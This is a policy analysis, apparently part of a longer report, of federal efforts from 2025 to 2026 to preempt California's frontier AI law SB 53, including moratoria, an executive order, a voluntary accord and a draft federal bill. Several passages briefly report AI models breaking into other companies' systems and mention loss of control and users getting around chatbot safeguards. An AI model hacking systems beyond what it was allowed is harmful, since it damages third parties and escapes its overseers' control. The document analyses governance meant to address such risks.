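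The moratorium would have frozen state duties without replacing them with federal ones. The rest of section 43201 gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems, partly by buying commercial AI. The budget bill became law on 4 July 2025, so the ten-year freeze would have lasted until July 2035 if it had stayed in the bill.

### Broadband money

To fit the budget rules, the Senate Commerce Committee's chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal grants. Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) gives his text of 5 June. Cruz's text tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which had about $42 billion to help states expand internet access. It added $500 million, which states could also spend on AI infrastructure, and blocked BEAD money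 for any state that violated the moratorium.

Cruz also dropped the exception for criminal laws. Alvarez notes that this could have stopped Utah from prosecuting people under its law on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. She also argues that the ban would have bound every state, whether or not it took the new money, because the text still unconditionally barred states from enforcing their AI laws.

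Cruz revised the text in June after the Senate parliamentarian raised concerns, changing the "moratorium" to a "temporary pause". He said only the new $500 million was at stake. Doug Calidas of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told Axios (2025) that the administration could also rescind existing grants and restore them only to states that accepted the pause. Opponents on the Senate Commerce Committee warned that every state would have to certify compliance, even if it wanted none of the new money.

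On 27 June, Senate Democrats announced that the parliamentarian would allow the pause only if its conditions applied to just the $500 million (Axios, *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*, 2025). But Arnold and Bullock (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, thought a court would most likely read the text as applying the conditions to all $42.45 billion, and they found the same flaw in the version before the Senate on 30 June.

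If the pause was only a funding condition, California could have kept SB 53 by turning down the money. Giving up a share of $500 million would have cost a state of California's size relatively little, but losing its whole broadband grant would have been much harder to justify to rural residents waiting for a connection.

### The Blackburn–Cruz deal and the 99–1 vote

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the measure's most important Republican critic. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the pause to five years. It exempted generally applicable laws, including those on deceptive practices, child online safety, and a person's name, voice or likeness. To qualify, a law had to deal with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

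R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* welcomed the deal, but the burden test may have undone the exemptions. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, concluded that the ELVIS Act would probably fail the test because nearly all of the law's burden falls on AI companies. Cantwell said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect* that social media companies would use the test against lawsuits over children's addiction to their products. She may have overstated how often that defense would work, but companies would have tried it.

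The deal would not have exempted any part of SB 53 from the freeze. Even the ban on misleading statements, which resembles a law on deceptive practices, would have failed the requirement of general applicability. For SB 53, the deal would only have moved the end of the freeze from 2035 to 2030.

Blackburn abandoned the compromise the next day. In a statement quoted by Alvarez, she said the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She wanted Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework before it blocked state laws. That night she joined Cantwell in offering an amendment to strike the whole section.

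The Senate adopted the amendment after 4 a.m. on 1 July 2025. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that even Cruz voted for it. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the entire budget bill, cast the only vote against it. Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it, and that Trump had called it "terrific".

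The 99–1 margin therefore exaggerates how many senators opposed a freeze. After the deal collapsed, its supporters had little reason to cast a losing vote for it. Republicans held 53 seats, so with Democrats united against the measure, four Republican defections were enough to remove it. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) attributes the defeat to such a "small rebellion."

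### The defense bill

On 17 November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told Punchbowl News that Republican leaders wanted to put a ban on enforcing state AI laws into the defense bill. Trump endorsed the idea the next day. In a post, he asked Congress for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted in Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

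Late in the process, neither the House nor the Senate had included preemption in the defense bill it passed, and Scalise had released no text, according to MacKenzie's *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*. Several drafts were circulating, and Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* (2025) reported that they ranged from language mirroring SB 53 to a limited form of preemption. Some of the drafts would have replaced state rules with a narrow set of federal standards, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Insurance Journal (2025).

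The effect on SB 53 would have depended on which draft prevailed:

- If negotiators had reused the budget bill's wording, they would have frozen SB 53's framework and reporting duties weeks before those duties took effect. Developers would have had no federal duties in their place.
- A draft that copied SB 53 into federal law could have kept much the same duties. California might still have lost its role in enforcing them, since Congress could have sent incident reports to a federal agency instead of Cal OES and taken the power to seek penalties away from the state's attorney general.
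- A narrow federal standard could have fallen anywhere between these. Without the text, nobody can say which of SB 53's duties it would have preserved.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, led the final push for a moratorium, but the leaders of both Armed Services committees did not want it in their defense bill. Senators Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren, both Massachusetts Democrats, urged their party to oppose the whole bill if it contained a moratorium. Their threat was credible because Democrats had enough votes to filibuster.

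On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit", as Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) quotes him, but said Republicans were still looking at other places. Later that month Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws.

### The case for a freeze

Supporters argued mainly that companies cannot follow 50 sets of rules. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025) that "AI doesn't understand state borders". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar point at a Senate hearing in May. The idea also had some Democratic support. A spokesman for Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, told IAPP (*Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*) that Polis backed the moratorium, even though his state had passed one of the country's broadest AI laws.

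State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in 2025, so the worry about a patchwork of state laws was reasonable, though less so for frontier safety. When Scalise revived the idea of a freeze in November, SB 53 was the only state frontier safety law. New York's governor did not sign the RAISE Act until December.

Alvarez, who opposed the moratorium, accepts that some smaller AI firms worried about the cost of complying with different state laws, and says their concerns "may not be baseless". But she argues that the largest companies would have gained at least as much from a freeze. SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on large frontier developers, and a startup that builds a product on someone else's model has no duties under it.

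Supporters of the freeze also said that state rules would help China catch up. In November the California Attorney General (2025) replied that California was home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies and that sensible state regulation could coexist with innovation. The figure shows that California's existing laws had not driven the industry away, but not what effect SB 53 would have, because that law was not yet in force.

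Some Republicans saw a freeze as a way to make Congress act. Senator Todd Young of Indiana called it a "hand-forcing mechanism", according to IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress*, and apparently preferred one that ended with Trump's term. Representative Jay Obernolte of California thought it would give Congress time to write federal rules. But a freeze could just as easily have reduced the pressure on Congress, because companies that wanted no regulation would already have had what they wanted and could have spent the next ten years opposing any federal bill.

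### The case against

The most common objection was that Congress offered nothing in return. State Senator James Maroney, a Connecticut Democrat, told Whitford (2025), in *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states*, that preemption without a federal standard was "legislative malpractice." The objection clearly applied to the budget moratorium, but less clearly to the defense-bill drafts that included federal standards.

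Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also lobbied against the moratorium. One was Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote that a moratorium would let companies market dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability". The moratorium might have left general liability law in place, allowing her suit to continue, but it would have stopped states from enforcing new safety rules written for chatbots.

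Many Republicans objected because they wanted to protect their states' authority. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, led a letter from Republican governors. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* counts 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, and Washington State's Democratic attorney general, Nick Brown, appeared together to oppose the measure. More than 260 state legislators signed a letter opposing it. By November, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, was another prominent Republican opponent.

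California officials had the most to lose from the summer moratorium. By The Markup's count, it threatened 20 existing state AI laws and another 30 proposals before the legislature. Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker both opposed it. Becker said that states needed flexibility "in the absence of a strong federal standard", which left room for a federal law that would set one.

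### What sponsors changed

Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* concluded in December 2025 that preemption without a meaningful federal substitute was "dead in the water". Alvarez had blamed the summer defeat largely on drafting, since Cruz had to awkwardly rework the provision to fit the budget rules. Those rules didn't apply to the defense bill, and the attempt still failed, which favors Transformer's explanation. This evidence is not conclusive, because the committee leaders might have rejected any controversial rider.

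The next major House proposal was quite different. Obernolte released the draft Great American AI Act with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft paired preemption with federal duties on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and let state attorneys general enforce the new federal standards, according to a document from Trahan's office quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

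Other sponsors offered child safety rules in exchange for preemption, which was close to what Blackburn had demanded in 2025. By June 2026 she was negotiating such a package with the White House, according to IAPP's *The plan to trade kids safety rules for AI preemption*.

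## The White House's executive order and voluntary accord

On 11 December 2025, nine days after House Republicans gave up on using the defense bill to override state AI laws, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Congress had twice declined to override those laws, so the order directed federal agencies to act against them with existing powers: lawsuits, grant conditions and regulatory proceedings. A year later, the order has not displaced any part of SB 53.

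The text of the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), says that state AI laws create a patchwork of 50 regimes, which is hardest on start-ups, that some push companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some regulate conduct outside the state's borders. It singles out only Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which it says may force models to give false results. It does not mention SB 53 or California.

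### Why the order cannot preempt state law

The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties priority over state law. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, so it is not on that list, and it can bind anyone else only if the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power. President George W. Bush told state courts to reconsider the cases of certain foreign prisoners, as an international court had required, but the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that Texas did not have to obey. Federal agencies can preempt state law through regulations, but only within the authority that Congress has given them.

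Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this objection within days. He wrote in an op-ed that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

Butler is right, but the order mostly does not claim that power. It says the administration "must act with the Congress" to get a national standard, and it directs agencies to stay within existing law, so the strength of each part depends on the law behind it. The administration argues that many state laws already violate the Constitution or federal statutes, and that agencies can act on those violations while Congress deliberates.

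### The litigation task force

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department set it up in a memo of 9 January 2026, according to S&P Global. The task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

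The first big test was in Colorado, where the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over the state's AI Act. No court ruled on the act's validity. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices, and EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably added to the pressure to replace the act, though Polis had supported the 2025 moratorium and may not have needed much persuading.

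In August, the Justice Department also backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on "nudify" tools, which generate fake nude images of real people. A federal judge was then considering whether to block the ban, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026).

The department does not appear to have sued over SB 53. The law is a less attractive target than Colorado's because it contains no rules on discrimination or on what developers' models may say. The largest developers have also not been seeking relief from the law, and OpenAI urged California in August to make it stricter.

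In November, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) described a second Justice Department task force. Unlike the first, it coordinates the department's own criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

### The list of "onerous" laws

The order required the Commerce Department to publish an evaluation of state AI laws by 11 March 2026, identifying "onerous" ones and those the task force should challenge. At a minimum, the evaluation had to identify laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel developers to disclose or report information in a way that violates the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution.

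SB 53 was an obvious candidate under the second category because it mostly requires disclosure and reporting. Commerce would still have had to conclude that those requirements might be unconstitutional.

Commerce missed the deadline. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that the department had neither completed nor announced the evaluation. It is unclear whether the department has done so since. Broadband Breakfast's review of the year's federal preemption efforts, published on 29 November, covers the order, the White House's legislative proposals and a draft statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but does not mention a list of onerous state laws. There is therefore no confirmed federal finding that SB 53 is onerous.

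Such a finding would not invalidate SB 53. The finding matters because other parts of the order depend on it, including the broadband conditions and the task given to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

Axios reported that the White House has also called legislators in Republican-led states to get AI bills changed. These informal calls need no legal authority, and they may have more effect than the list would have had in states whose leaders want to stay on good terms with Trump, but they are unlikely to sway California's legislators.

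### Broadband money

The order revived the idea behind Ted Cruz's 2025 amendment. It told Commerce to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment" money from BEAD, the federal broadband program. Non-deployment money is what remains of a state's grant after the state has paid to build networks. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* put the national total at about $21 billion.

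Commerce missed the March deadline for these conditions too. At the end of June, Arielle Roth, who heads the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency in charge of the program, promised Congress guidance "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). In early September, NTIA said more guidance was not coming soon (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). By the end of the month, senators from both parties were demanding answers (Roll Call, *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds*, 2026), and states still did not know how they could use all their money (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

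The delay has hurt states whether or not they regulate AI. There is no public sign that California or any other state has lost broadband money because of an AI law.

If Commerce tried to withhold the money, it would face several legal limits. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. But it said conditions on federal grants must be clear and must relate to the purpose of the spending. In 2012 the Court ruled that Congress had gone too far by threatening to take away all of states' Medicaid funding, because the threat left them no real choice but to comply.

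Those cases concern conditions that Congress imposed. The president has no spending power of his own, so an agency can add a condition only if a statute authorizes it. In 2018, the Ninth Circuit held that Trump could not withhold federal grants from "sanctuary" cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement, because Congress had not authorized doing so.

The order relies on provisions of the broadband statute that give NTIA some discretion over how states use leftover money. But approving what a state buys is different from disqualifying the state over an unrelated law. In 2025, the Senate also voted to remove a similar condition from the budget bill. That vote did not change the statute, but it makes it harder to argue that Commerce already had the power to impose such a condition.

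The condition must also relate to broadband. The administration reasons that AI applications increase demand for fast internet, so state laws that hold back AI undermine federally funded networks. *BEAD Non-deployment Complications*, a post on the broadband consultant's blog POTs and PANs, objects that the same reasoning would let NTIA punish a state for regulating any web service that uses a lot of bandwidth. The post also summarizes a Lawfare article that concluded the states would have a strong argument in court.

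The order also requires every federal agency to consider limiting discretionary grants to states that have no conflicting AI laws or that sign a binding agreement not to enforce them while the grant lasts. If California signed such an agreement covering SB 53, the bill would remain law, but the attorney general could not seek penalties under it. Employees could probably still bring their own whistleblower suits. California does not appear to have signed any such agreement.

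### The FCC and the FTC

On paper, the FCC's task is the order's most direct threat to SB 53. The commission must open a proceeding to consider national rules on what AI developers disclose and report, which would override conflicting state laws. But the 90-day period for doing so starts only when Commerce publishes the list of onerous laws. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia asked the FCC in December 2025 not to preempt their laws, according to POTs and PANs.

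The FCC would struggle to show that it has this power. Its statutes cover communications by wire and radio, and a company that trains a model is not a communications carrier. The FCC ran into a similar problem when it tried to stop state net neutrality laws, which bar internet providers from favoring some websites over others. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit declined to block California's version because the FCC had given up the authority to regulate that conduct and so could not preempt state rules. Courts also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, following a 2024 Supreme Court decision.

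If the FCC adopted a valid standard, Cal OES might be able to designate the standard's incident-reporting rules as a substitute for the state's own.

The FTC's task rests on a stranger theory, that a state law can force developers to violate the federal ban on deceptive business practices. The administration argues that if a model gives an accurate answer and a state law requires the developer to change it to avoid unequal results for different groups, the developer is deceiving its users.

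The FTC also missed its March deadline. On 1 July it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The draft treats state laws like Colorado's original AI Act as preempted by implication wherever they conflict with "a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the commission "does not have the authority to preempt state law". The statement was still a proposal in late November.

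EPIC's reply is slightly too broad, because the federal ban on deception could displace a state law that actually required deception. But a policy statement only announces how an agency interprets the law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's claim, in the preamble to a regulation, that federal law preempted certain injury suits. The theory also assumes that there is one truthful output and that the state requires a different one, which would be hard to prove for most discrimination rules.

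None of this affects SB 53 much. The law does not require any model to change its answers, and its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk serves the same purpose as the federal ban on deception.

### The Commerce Clause and the pork case

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred that this power also limits what states can do when Congress has not acted, a principle called the dormant Commerce Clause. A state usually may not discriminate against businesses from other states. Courts can also strike down a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

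The order's complaint that states regulate "beyond State borders" draws on this doctrine. Its practical point is fair, because a company trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so it can't follow California's rules on development only in California.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes that argument much harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small enclosures. Since the state imports nearly all its pork, most of the farmers who had to change their practices were elsewhere. The producers accepted that the law did not discriminate against other states, but argued that it was invalid because its practical effect was to control farming outside California.

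All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws that influence behavior in other states. Many ordinary state laws do this, and a company that sells in a state normally has to follow that state's product rules.

The producers also lost on the balancing test, but only by 5 to 4, and the majority disagreed about why. Some thought judges have no principled way to weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty. Others thought the producers had not shown a substantial enough burden. Six justices accepted that courts can strike down a nondiscriminatory law whose burdens are excessive, so the Justice Department could still bring such a claim.

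SB 53 would probably survive it. The law applies equally to developers from any state, and many of the largest are based in California. Pork producers had to rebuild barns or give up a huge market, whereas a developer can publish one framework for the whole country. It can also satisfy California's and New York's reporting deadlines by meeting the earlier one. A court would weigh these modest costs against a state's interest in preventing mass deaths.

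The argument would be stronger against some of the laws California is considering. The law in *Ross* set a condition on sales within the state, and the Court distinguished it from laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state. A California order to shut down a model running in a Texas data center, or a limit on how much computing a company may use for AI research there, would look more like direct control of out-of-state activity.

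### Compelled disclosure

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. The rules are looser for commercial disclosures. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have usually upheld requirements to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product or service if they are reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not unduly burdensome. For other compelled speech, the government has to meet a more demanding test.

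The Ninth Circuit has been skeptical of California laws that require companies to give opinions. In 2024, it ruled against requirements that social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation. That year, it also ruled that California probably could not require online businesses to assess and report the risk that their services would expose children to harmful content. Both laws required companies to make judgments about controversial speech.

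Some of the disclosures SB 53 requires are more factual than others. A model's release date and supported languages are plain facts, and so is most of what a company would put in an incident report. The published framework and the summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments are more open to legal challenge because they contain the developer's judgments about how dangerous its models could become. A challenger would call these judgments compelled opinions on a disputed scientific question.

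California would answer that it regulates a product's physical dangers, such as help with biological weapons, not the ideas the product expresses. It could add that SB 53 lets each developer choose its own standards. That seems the better argument, but the Ninth Circuit cases leave real doubt. If a court struck down the framework duty, SB 53's severability clause should preserve the reporting and whistleblower provisions.

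The most relevant ruling so far concerns another California law, which requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data. A federal district court refused xAI's request to block the law. According to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, the state has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision, arguing that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency.

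The ruling is encouraging for California, but it denied an early injunction and did not finally settle whether the law is valid. If the Ninth Circuit sides with xAI, even SB 53's factual disclosures could be at risk. A ruling for the state would help those disclosures but might not settle the question for SB 53's frameworks, because they forecast risk, which is not a matter of fact like the contents of a dataset.

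The right against compelled speech belongs to the developer, and the federal government ordinarily can't assert it on the developer's behalf. The Justice Department can therefore best make this argument by supporting a developer's lawsuit, as it did for xAI in Minnesota.

### The legislative recommendations

The order also directed White House advisers to draft recommendations for a federal law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. It directed them not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, computing and data center infrastructure, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that these limits were missing from an earlier draft, which leaked and met opposition in Congress, including from Republicans. The limits apply only to the recommendations, so they do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

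The White House published four pages of recommendations on 20 March 2026. Axios described them as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan.

The White House (2026) asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose undue burdens and to bar states from regulating AI development. It reasoned that development is inherently interstate and affects foreign policy and national security. States would also be barred from penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. They could still apply general laws, such as those on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, decide where data centers go, and set rules for their own use of AI.

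A statute like this would displace nearly all of SB 53, which is about how companies develop frontier models and manage their risks. California could argue that the whistleblower provisions regulate employment instead. The recommendations proposed no federal version of SB 53's frameworks or incident reports, a weakness on frontier safety that they shared with the 2025 moratorium. They also opposed creating a new federal body to make AI rules. They included some protections for children and creators, which could attract members of Congress worried about those subjects.

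EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Axios had already reported that congressional Republicans would struggle to fit everything the White House wanted into one bill with bipartisan support.

### The September 2026 accord

By the summer, the administration was paying more attention to safety, but its measures were still voluntary. On 2 June, Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government early access to their models. The final order cut the review period to 30 days, from 90 in an earlier version, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Then OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems.

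On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Each company promises to adopt robust internal controls, monitor them internally, have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The companies also agreed to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

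Trump called the accord "morally binding", which in practice means nobody can enforce it in court. The reports mention no penalties and no duty to publish the audits. Trump said he was considering a board of about ten people to watch over the industry and would name an official to oversee the agreement. But that same day he promised that the government would not limit AI's development.

The accord leaves room for legislation, saying that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps". Amodei called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

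Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that outside experts were divided over the accord. Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California thought it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that the public should put so much faith in self-policing after the recent hacks. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which researches internet policy, argued that only liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks. The companies had already adopted or committed to some of the promised measures.

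The auditing promise goes further than SB 53, which does not require an outside audit. An auditor with good access could find problems that a published framework would not reveal. But the company could presumably choose the auditor, limit its access and keep the findings private.

The accord has no effect on state law because it is a voluntary pledge, not a statute or regulation, and California is not a party to it. SB 53's exception for federal contracts probably does not cover such a pledge. The accord also does not prevent companies from publishing a framework or reporting incidents to Cal OES.

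SB 53 could make parts of the accord enforceable. If a large developer included the accord's promise of external audits in its published framework and then failed to carry them out, California's attorney general could seek a penalty. A developer that falsely claimed to have passed an audit of its catastrophic-risk controls could also violate the state's ban on misleading statements. Companies can avoid the penalty for missed audits by leaving the promise out of their frameworks.

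## The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. It would impose federal duties on the companies that build the most advanced AI models and, for three years, stop states from regulating how anyone develops a model. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, a think-tank analysis, calls it the most significant attempt in Congress to establish federal governance of frontier AI.

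Nobody has formally introduced the full draft, so it has no bill number and no committee has voted on it. Obernolte's office explained in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the sponsors wanted comments before introducing it. The text dated 2 June still appears to be the only public version.

Parts of the draft have moved separately. On 25 June, the House Science Committee took up two of its ideas, a permanent legal basis for CAISI and a national pool of computing for researchers (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The committee adopted a substitute text from Obernolte for the AI Security and Innovation Act and sent the bill to the full House, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*. On 23 July, the sponsors introduced a reworked version of the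 frontier rules as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### Which companies it covers

Obernolte and Trahan's draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* takes much of its title on frontier models from SB 53. It keeps California's 10^26-operation threshold for a frontier model, so the federal rules could miss the same leading models as SB 53.

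The bill defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained or started training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. California's law has no minimum revenue for frontier developers. Under both the bill and California's law, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue is a large frontier developer.

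Under the $50 million minimum, a laboratory with billions in investment but nothing yet to sell would have none of the draft's frontier duties. The preemption clause would still protect it from state rules on development.

The Act's definition of catastrophic risk uses California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage but does not require the harm to come from a single incident, so sixty deaths in sixty separate incidents could count. Its weapons category covers assistance "that is not publicly available" instead of California's expert-level help. A developer might argue that this wording excludes a model that coaches a novice through published science, even though biosecurity experts worry about such coaching.

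### What developers would publish and report

Large frontier developers would have a year from enactment to write, publish and start complying with a frontier AI framework. As under SB 53, they would have to explain in the framework how they set risk thresholds, test models against them, and decide whether to release a model or use it internally. The rules for reviewing and updating the framework are much the same as SB 53's.

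The draft also lets the Secretary of Commerce issue regulations on the "thresholds, methodologies, and other considerations" that companies use to assess and manage catastrophic risk. California leaves those choices to the developer. Depending on how strict the Commerce Department wanted to be, it could use this provision to set substantive safety standards or to require only paperwork.

All frontier developers, including those below the $500 million threshold, would have to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report would contain the same basic facts about the model as California's version, along with the catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. The draft ties those assessments to the developer's framework. Smaller companies don't need a framework, so they could probably leave that part blank. Companies could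 redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they described and justified the redactions and kept the original for five years.

Two provisions are weaker than they first appear. CAISI would have to open a confidential channel for large developers to report catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, but the draft doesn't require developers to use it. The sponsors may have meant to include that requirement. The ban on false statements covers only a developer's knowing misstatements in a transparency report. A misleading claim in a framework or a press interview would not violate it, though other laws might apply.

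The incident rules are stronger than California's. The draft lists three kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft
- a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures
- loss of control of the model

None of these requires anyone to be hurt. Cal OES concluded that the July 2026 Hugging Face hack fell below California's reporting threshold. But under this draft, OpenAI would probably have had to report it as a loss of control if the models involved were large enough to count as frontier models.

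The second category may be too broad. Users constantly find ways around chatbots' safeguards, and each workaround is arguably a failure of risk mitigation. Read literally, the provision could overwhelm CAISI with trivial reports, and Commerce would probably have to narrow it by regulation.

The deadlines match California's, with 15 days to report an incident to CAISI and 24 hours to report one that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The sponsors' section-by-section summary describes the 24-hour reports as going to CAISI, but under the draft they go to a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction over the incident. CAISI might therefore learn of the most urgent incidents two weeks after the police do. Members of the public could also send reports, and from January 2028 CAISI would give Congress and the president an anonymized annual summary.

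### The auditors

The biggest addition to California's model is compulsory outside auditing. Within a year of enactment, and twice a year after that, each large frontier developer would have to retain an independent verification organization, or IVO, licensed by CAISI. Applicants for a license would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for testing a developer's safeguards. CAISI would have to revoke the license if, among other things, the auditor's methods became obsolete or models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected.

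An IVO would check whether the company was obeying the law and following its own framework, and would also judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. SB 53 doesn't require that judgment, so a company can comply with SB 53 indefinitely while following a weak framework.

The draft's test for "good enough" is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This standard is hard to audit. Suppose a developer expects its model to speed up drug discovery and save thousands of lives a year, and an auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that someone will use it to start an epidemic. The auditor has to estimate how many people the epidemic would kill and decide how far to believe the company's forecast about drugs. Two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions, and a company with ambitious enough forecasts could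 justify a lot of risk.

The company would have to give the auditor timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The company could impose narrow security and confidentiality rules, but the auditor would have to describe any material limit in its report. These terms are much better than those after the Hugging Face hack, when the investigators OpenAI chose agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards had been.

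The auditor's report would go to CAISI and to state attorneys general who opted in. Within 30 days of the audit, the company would file a response that included the auditor's signed opinion on whether the planned fixes were adequate. If a new capability or other development later invalidated a finding, the auditor would have seven days to tell CAISI, and the company would have another seven to respond. CAISI could order an extra audit, for instance after a critical safety incident.

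The public would see much less, because the reports would be exempt from the federal Freedom of Information Act and CAISI would publish only periodic summaries of findings across companies. Customers might therefore never learn that a particular developer had failed.

A bad audit would not stop a release either. The audit section penalizes a company that fails to hire an auditor, denies the auditor access, keeps no records, or omits or misstates something in its response. A company could therefore accurately report an auditor's finding of inadequate safeguards and release the model anyway without incurring these penalties. The government could still act if the company had broken its own framework or a Commerce regulation. Otherwise, the audit's main effect would be to alert officials to the problem.

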